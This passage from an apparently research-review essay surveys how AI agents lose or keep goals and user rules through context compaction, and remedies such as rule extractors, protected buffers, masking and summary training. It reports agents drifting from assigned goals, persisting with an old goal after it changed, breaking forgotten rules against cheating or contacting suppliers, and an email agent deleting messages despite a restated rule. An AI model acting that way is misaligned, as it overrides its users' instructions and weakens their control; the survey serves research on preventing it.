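This result does not necessarily conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that coding kept models near the default. The two studies measured different things, and an assistant that names a favorite programming language is still recognizably an assistant. In the sessions that Ding and colleagues studied, models almost always still identified themselves correctly, but their willingness to express preferences changed. That change is little evidence of whether they still pursued the user's goal, but it does show that an agent can lose much of its history in a compaction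 without returning to its default manner.

### When earlier behavior persists

Experiments on simulated stock trading support the idea that agents continue what they have been doing. The first, *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), tested four models from 2024. Each managed a fund with the goal of either maximizing profits or minimizing carbon emissions, while news articles and emails pushed it toward the other goal. When the system prompt only stated the goal, agents drifted from both goals. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is complete drift, they scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. A more forceful prompt greatly reduced the drift.

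In another version, the agent first had to pursue profit as a temporary step and then return to its main goal of reducing emissions. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more the agents kept pursuing profit afterward. Arike and colleagues tested three explanations. They first replaced the temporary phase with filler of the same length to see whether the instruction was simply too far back in the context, and most of the drift disappeared. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings. Drift increased with the number of random replies, which suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier turns, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant. They also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini continue each other's histories to see whether some models are better at reminding themselves of the main goal.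 GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued Sonnet's history than its own, and Sonnet drifted more when it continued GPT-4o mini's. But a large gap between the two models remained, and most of the individual differences were not statistically significant.

Newer models resist pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading experiment with models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the forceful prompt, nearly all of them held to the profit goal for 30 steps. Only GPT-4o mini drifted to any real extent.

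The same models did worse when they continued from the history of another model that had already drifted from its goal. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o mini run until it drifted, then gave its history to another model, with the correct goal still in the system prompt. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Most models recovered in a second environment, where agents set the order of the queue in a hospital emergency room, so the effect depends heavily on the task.

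In the most relevant test, a model spent 15 steps maximizing profits, then the researchers changed the goal in its system prompt to minimizing emissions without announcing the change. Over the next ten steps, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximizing profits. Sonnet usually adopted the new goal with extended thinking on, and the GPT and Gemini models adopted it right away. In almost every run, the model followed one goal or the other completely.

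For the models that did not switch, the old goal was gone from the system prompt but still visible in their past actions. They were probably not returning to a default. In the earlier experiment, agents drifted further from profit than toward it, so any default leaning between the two goals is more likely toward low emissions. That comparison is rough, since it involves different models and the messages for each side may not have been equally persuasive. Some of the persistence may also come from the news articles and emails that argued for profit during the last ten steps.

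Agents also failed to undo what they had done for an earlier goal. In one version of the trading experiment, newer models that had recognized that a temporary goal was over put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the ones they had bought for that goal, although the system prompt required them to. A compacting agent could similarly leave half-finished work from an abandoned plan in place.

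Continuing its recent behavior can help an agent that has lost its goal. If the agent has been following the user's instructions, its latest steps reflect them, and copying those steps preserves the goal after the instructions themselves are gone. But compaction also removes most of the earlier turns that the agent could copy. This persistence may therefore be weaker after a compaction than in the trading experiments, unless the harness keeps recent steps word for word or the summary describes the old approach as the plan.

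Stored memories can carry a trait in the same way. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) gave an agent a profile that called for careful answers acknowledging uncertainty, then switched it to one that called for quick, decisive answers. The agent's answers changed as expected. After the agent had accumulated memories under the new profile, Tallam restored the careful profile but kept the memories. GPT-4.1 mini answered five workplace dilemmas, such as whether to install a security patch with incomplete information, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers.

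| Condition | Decisiveness | Fit with the current profile |
|---|---|---|
| Careful profile, no memories | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive profile, no memories | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive profile, with memories | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Careful profile restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The share of the change that remained after the reset is (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0), or 68 percent. But the memories came from interactions in which users repeatedly asked for speed and confidence, which conflicts with the careful profile, and it is reasonable for an agent to compromise between the two. The result shows that deleting an instruction from one place doesn't help much if the same instruction remains elsewhere, but it doesn't show that a trait can persist after every text that supports it is removed.

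A second experiment by Tallam tried to avoid this problem. It used GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and its memories were 50 short technical questions and answers unrelated to decisiveness. Answers still differed from the originals after the profile returned to normal. Tallam says that the experiment cannot separate a residue in memory from the general effect of adding text to the context. The general effect seems more likely to me, because the memories were the same text whatever the profile had been, so they could hardly contain a trace of it. They were also brief, and GPT-4o mini's answers averaged 575 characters with the original profile restored, compared with 1,580 before any memories were added.

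### Tasks that outlast their rules

Drift in no consistent direction has the least evidence, partly because few experiments could detect it. Menon and colleagues found large differences between runs of the same model after a handover, and summaries of one long history can vary a good deal from sample to sample. But these differences don't necessarily mean that agents drift away from their defaults. If one agent loses the rule about French and another loses the rule about suppliers, they will behave differently from each other even if each has returned to its default on the point it lost. The agent that received fragments of its assignment and invented a bug to fix is closer to an example of drift in no consistent direction.

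The prediction that agents keep the task and lose only the rules fits the compaction experiments best. Coding agents kept scoring well after their summaries had dropped most of the rules against cheating, and the agents Ying and colleagues tested kept working toward the assigned goal while breaking the rules they had lost.

These agents do seem to return to something like their defaults on the rules they lost. In Chen's experiment, agents that had lost a company rule broke it almost as often as agents that had never received it. Effective retention is based on the same kind of comparison. These are the closest available measurements of a return to a separately measured default after a summary, but they concern single rules, mostly after one compaction.

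Coding tasks may make goals look more durable than they are. A coding agent that loses its task description still has a directory of half-written code and failing tests that make the task fairly obvious. But a request to bargain for the seller, or to treat every figure with suspicion, may leave no trace in any file. An agent that lost such an instruction could recover it only from its summary and recent messages.

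## What keeps a goal intact across many rewrites

A developer can protect a goal by having the harness supply the goal and the rules again after each rewrite, by rewriting less of the history, or by training the model to write better summaries. Researchers have mostly tested these remedies by counting surviving rules or solved tasks, so the evidence about goals themselves is often indirect.

### Storing rules outside the summary

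Wang and colleagues, who built the CONPACT tests, use a second, smaller model to collect the user's rules. This extractor, Qwen3.5-9B, is prompted but not specially trained. After every user message, it reads the message, the agent's previous reply and the rules collected so far. It uses the reply only to interpret phrases such as "do that going forward", and the earlier rules only to avoid duplicates.

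The extractor is prompted to keep an instruction only if it would clearly still apply when the user asks an unrelated question several turns later. It restates each of these instructions in one sentence and adds it to the list, along with the user's words that support it. At each compaction, the harness places the list after the new summary. The summarizer cannot alter the list, so each instruction is rewritten only once, however many times the agent compacts its history.

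The table shows the results as percentages, averaged over compaction methods.

| History | Rules in the summary | Rules in the list | Compliance, summary only | Compliance, summary and list | Compliance, rule restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6 | 93.7 | 54.4 | 96.2 | 98.4 |
| Research | 5.4 | 95.1 | 53.7 | 96.3 | 96.0 |
| Chat | 1.1 | 90.3 | 53.9 | 93.4 | 94.4 |

The extractor adds little computation. It took 0.03 seconds for a research history with one user message and at most 13 seconds for a chat history with about 257.

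However, these conditions were favorable because every rule began with "For the rest of this session", which left little doubt that it was meant to last. The instruction in the inbox incident, not to act until told to, is harder to classify. It could be a lasting rule or part of a single request, and under its prompt, the extractor should skip instructions that concern only the current task.

Wang and colleagues also measured compliance on the first request after compaction, when the list was the last thing in the model's context. By the next compaction, the list could be 100,000 tokens back, and gpt-oss-120b often failed to apply a rule at that distance even in an uncompacted history. A harness may therefore have to repeat the list between compactions as well.

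The extractor missed action rules most often. It kept 88 percent of them on average and 83 percent in chats, compared with 97 percent of preferences. A rule about sending messages or running commands is therefore more likely to be lost than a preference for metric units, although breaking the rule usually does more harm. These retention rates don't account for instructions that the extractor stored by mistake, such as a one-time request saved as a lasting rule.

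The extractor is designed to leave out the task itself, so it cannot protect the goal. Keeping the original task prompt in context protects both the goal and any rules in the prompt, without a classifier that could misread them. In the research histories, where the user wrote only one message, this would have preserved every rule. But a long prompt takes up space in every call, and it omits anything the user added later. A harness could combine the two methods by keeping the first message word for word and extracting rules from the rest.

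Chen tested a harness that keeps the company's rules from being paraphrased by copying them into a protected buffer and reinserting them word for word after each compaction. Violations fell to zero in all seven models, and the method added about 47 tokens per compaction. Agents still completed 99 percent of permitted actions, compared with 90 percent when the policy was simply in the context, so the repeated rules did not appear to make them overcautious. The rules were short, and the test request came soon after the compaction.

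*The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) describes TypeCompact, which labels the rules in an agent's configuration before compaction. Ordinary code then checks for the labeled rules and restores any that are missing. It made 27 restorations, at most one per compaction, so 46% of compactions needed a repair. If the rules don't all fit, which is more likely with longer lists, TypeCompact reports the result as unsafe instead of silently cutting some. The rules always fit when the target was half the original length.

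A harness can also tell the agent that its memory is a summary. In *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself*, Waites (2026) asked an agent with a summary in its context whether it had gone through compaction. The agent said it hadn't and described the summary as a briefing from the system. After Waites added a line giving the number of compactions, the agent answered correctly. This is one informal exchange. An agent can't learn from a count what it has lost, but the count might prompt it to check its files or ask the user.

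### Rewriting less of the history

Another approach is to delete bulky material, most obviously tool outputs, and leave the rest in its original words. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) found that tool outputs made up about 84 percent of the tokens in a coding agent's average turn. With observation masking, the harness replaces tool outputs more than ten turns old with short placeholders but keeps all the agent's reasoning and actions.

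The comparison of masking with summaries used the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified. The summarizing agents condensed 21 turns at a time and kept the latest ten unchanged. Each cell gives the share of problems solved and the average cost per problem.

| Model | Full history | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
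| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

Masking was the cheapest method in four of the five cases, and agents solved about as many problems with it as with summaries. The exception was Gemini with thinking, where masking did better than summaries but both did significantly worse than keeping the full history.

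Summaries also made some runs longer, with Gemini without thinking averaging 52 turns with summaries and 44 with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that summaries hide signs of failure that would otherwise lead an agent to stop. If so, a summary that records the goal correctly can still distort the agent's view of its progress.

Both methods kept the task prompt, so the experiment provides little evidence about which one protects goals better. Masking can also lose rules that an agent reads in a file, such as a project's conventions. These disappear with the rest of that tool output ten turns later, unless the agent has repeated them in its own reasoning.

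Masking slows the growth of the history but doesn't stop it, so a long enough run still needs summaries. Lindenbauer and colleagues therefore tried masking first and summarizing only after 43 turns instead of the original 21, which roughly halves the number of rewrites. On 50 problems, this cost 7 percent less than masking alone and 11 percent less than summaries alone. The same combination with the 21-turn interval raised costs.

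Semenov and Dorofeev (2026), in *Beyond Compaction*, go further and avoid summarizing during compaction. Their agent marks the start and end of each stretch of work and labels it as exploration or action. For each action, it also names the explorations that the action relied on. When the context exceeds its budget, a fixed procedure removes the oldest finished actions first, because their results are already in the files. It removes an exploration only after every action that depends on it is gone. It never removes the user's messages, and it reports a problem if it cannot meet the budget without removing them.

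In the main test, GPT-5.4 worked through all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 in one session of about 80 million tokens, with a context budget of 80,000 tokens. It solved 68.3 percent on average, compared with 68.4 percent when each task had a fresh session. The tasks were independent and each new one arrived in full, so forgetting earlier work did no harm. The result shows that a long session need not degrade an agent's work, but the test didn't measure whether one early goal lasts through 80 million tokens.

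In a small case study closer to that question, the agent added a feature to the Linux kernel and then had to build on it. With ordinary compaction, the summary described what the feature did but left out details needed for the next step, so the agent had to explore the code again. Structured eviction kept those details in context. Over the whole case study, eviction cost 23 percent less than compaction, although the agent later got stuck in a loop while configuring an emulator and needed help from a person.

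Structured eviction relies on the agent to label its work correctly, and a wrong label can lead the procedure to delete something the agent still needs. Frequent deletions also lose the discount that providers give for processing text that has not changed since the last call. A budget of 50,000 tokens cut costs to as little as a third of those at 120,000 or more, but tasks took up to twice as long because the agent kept rereading deleted material.

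Yang and colleagues' method of copying back old messages, RECAP, shares its name with an unrelated training method by Jiang and colleagues. Yang's RECAP stores the attention scores in a graph that also links each message to the earlier ones it drew on, so selecting a diagnosis can also bring back the error log it was based on. All the user's messages and the latest edit to each file stay in the context.

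Because the model computes attention anyway, the selection takes about 0.02 seconds. With Qwen3-Coder, Yang and colleagues estimate a delay of about 0.4 seconds before the next reply begins, compared with about 8 seconds for a Codex-style summary. Scores on repository tasks were almost the same (28.5 for the graph and 28.7 for summaries), but the graph kept about three times as many tokens in context.

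The other benchmark is more relevant to goals, because a simulated user reveals the requirements of a coding task over several messages. Qwen3-Coder solved 85 percent of these tasks with the graph, 75 percent with summaries and 66 percent with the full history. Keeping a random selection of old text also gave 75 percent, so much of the gain over the full history may come from removing the model's earlier attempts, which would otherwise influence its later ones. Keeping the user's messages but dropping the attention data gave 77 percent, so preserving the instructions accounts for only part of the result.

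### What the theory of compaction proves

Masking, eviction and graph selection mostly choose among existing pieces of text, while a summary can contain any text. Tirmazi and colleagues analyze both strategies. In their model, a compaction method reads the history and produces a message of limited length. The question arrives only afterward, and the agent must answer it from the message alone.

Compaction is equivalent to a standard problem in communication theory. Alice knows the history, Bob knows the question, and Alice can send Bob one message before he answers. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the shortest summary with a given error rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that lets Bob answer with that error rate. This holds because any way of writing and reading summaries is also a strategy for Alice and Bob, and vice versa. Known results about communication therefore apply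 to compaction.

One of these results shows that some information cannot be compressed much. Suppose an agent has recorded the software packages in a project and must later check whether any of them is on a list of vulnerable packages. If any package could be on that list, the summary has to be about as long as the original record, no matter how good the prompts or training are.

They also prove that free rewriting can be more compact than selection. Suppose a history mentions some of 1,024 known items, each of which takes 10 bits to name, and the summary must record which ones. A freely written summary can mark each item as present or absent with one bit, using 1,024 bits in total. A method that can only keep or drop items needs a budget of 10,240 bits to be right in every case.

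The theorem covers a single compaction. Tirmazi and colleagues leave open how errors grow over repeated compactions, which is the main question for a long-running agent. Word-for-word copying adds no errors however often it happens, so a method that selects text to copy could be safer over fifty compactions, even if it uses space less efficiently in one.

The theorem also requires the designer to specify which questions matter. If these concern only the next step of the work, a summary that omits "do not contact the suppliers" can be optimal. But if they include what the user has forbidden, the theory gives no reason why a summary would have to lose those rules, since a handful of rules takes up little space, as Chen's 47 tokens illustrate.

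### Training an agent through its own summaries

Developers can also use reinforcement learning, which makes behavior more likely when it leads to reward. *Training Composer for longer horizons* (Cassano and Rush) describes how Cursor, which makes a coding editor, trains its model Composer this way. During training, Composer works until its context reaches a fixed length, then writes a summary and continues from it. On hard tasks it does this several times. The reward at the end of the task applies to every token the model wrote, including the summaries, so training reinforces summaries from successful runs and discourages those from failed ones.

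Composer needs a prompt barely longer than "Please summarize the conversation", and its summaries average about 1,000 tokens. Cursor's best untrained method used a prompt of several thousand tokens and produced summaries of more than 5,000. On Cursor's internal benchmark, training halved the errors that compaction caused. *CompactionRL* (2026) reports gains on public benchmarks, including a 7-point rise to 66.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified for the open-weight model GLM-4.5-Air. The developers then used the method to train GLM-5.2.

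A single reward at the end is a crude signal, because a good summary may come before a careless mistake, or a bad one before a lucky recovery. Jiang and colleagues therefore score each summary by how much it changes what the agent does next. After a compaction, the agent continues from the summary. For every token it writes, the training software compares the probabilities the model assigns given the summary with those it assigns given the history before compaction. The distortion is

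D = Σ KL(P_summary ‖ P_history)

where the sum runs over the agent's tokens up to the next compaction. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. It is large when the summary makes likely something that the history made unlikely.

Take the agent that must not contact a company's suppliers, and treat its next step as a choice between emailing them and not doing so. With the rule in its history, it might email them with probability 0.01. If the summary omits the rule, the probability might be 0.5. The divergence is then

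0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.01) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.99) ≈ 1.61

If the summary had kept the rule and the probability had stayed at 0.01, the divergence would be 0. A reward for finishing the report might be the same whether or not the summary kept the rule.

Jiang and colleagues add this measure to the ordinary task reward in two ways. The model gets a lower reward for a summary that causes more distortion, and it learns to act after the summary as it would have with the earlier history. They tested the method on Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, with questions that require extensive searching and software problems. The table gives the percentage solved.

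| Training | Context limit in tokens | Search questions | Software problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32,000 | 40.7 | 45.8 |
| Task reward | 32,000 | 58.2 | 46.8 |
| Task reward and summary score only | 32,000 | 56.7 | 47.9 |
| Task reward and learning to act as before | 32,000 | 60.3 | 47.1 |
| Task reward and both | 32,000 | 62.8 | 51.1 |
| Task reward, no compaction | 128,000 | 63.8 | 55.5 |

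Scoring the summaries was not enough by itself, and it slightly lowered results on the search questions. The full method worked best, so some of the benefit comes from learning to act on a summary as well as to write one. The gain is less certain on the search questions than on software, because repeated evaluations of the trained model varied by almost as much as the improvement.

A reward for task success encourages a model to keep a rule in its summaries only if breaking the rule makes the task fail. Coding agents often finish their work after their summaries have lost the rules, so this training may do little to teach a model to keep them. It could even teach the model to drop them, since shorter summaries leave more room for work. Cassano and Rush publish one of Composer's summaries, which opens with the user's goal and mentions a file the user wanted it to use. That is encouraging,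 but the task would probably have failed if either detail had been missing.

The distortion measure penalizes any change in behavior, not only a failed task. Even so, a missing rule affects it only if the rule would have influenced the agent's actions before the next compaction, and only if the model follows the rule when it has the history. If the model ignores rules from 100,000 tokens back, training will teach it to ignore them after a summary too. At later compactions, the history used for comparison may begin with a summary that has already lost the rule.

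Jiang and colleagues did not test any of this. Their harness kept the task instructions through every compaction, and their benchmarks scored only the final result.

A more direct reward could adapt the method Salle and colleagues used to grade summaries of real coding sessions. A judge model assessed whether an agent that read only the summary would follow each rule. It labeled just 3 of the 269 rules as contradicted by the summaries, so such a reward would mainly have to discourage omissions. The developer would need training tasks with known rules, including some that never affect whether the task succeeds.

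### When the goal changes, or the agent ignores it

Protecting an instruction from change becomes a problem when the user changes their mind. In the two-goal example, an anchor always helps because the goal it restores is correct by assumption. Wang and colleagues' extractor adds rules to its list but has no step for removing them. If a user writes "don't delete anything until I tell you to" and later "go ahead and delete the newsletters", the extractor would probably skip the permission because it looks like an instruction for the current task. After the next compaction, the agent would see the old prohibition in full, but it would see the permission only if the summary mentioned it.

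The original task prompt has the same weakness when it is the only message the harness keeps. If the user corrects the request an hour later, the correction lasts only if each new summary includes it, while the outdated request is repeated word for word every time. Copying all the user's messages in order avoids this, since the agent can see which instruction came last. This adds clutter, but in Semenov and Dorofeev's long session the instructions for finished tasks presumably stayed in context to the end, without measurable harm. Those tasks were clearly over, though, and did not conflict with the current one.

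Waites's system lets either the user or the agent unpin a document that is no longer needed. This keeps the stored instructions current, but the agent can also lose its own goal by wrongly deciding to unpin it. Letting only the user's messages change the goal would be safer, but the harness would still have to identify those messages and could misread them, just as the extractor can misread a rule.

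An agent can also fail to follow an instruction that is current, correctly worded and visible to it. In the email sessions, the agent deleted messages even after the user restated the rule. The harness can enforce some rules without relying on the model's memory. The deletion tool in that experiment ran as soon as the agent called it. If the tool had required the user's confirmation, none of those deletions would have gone through, whatever the summary contained. This works for rules about specific actions, such as deleting files or sending email, but a harness cannot enforce an instruction to be skeptical this way.
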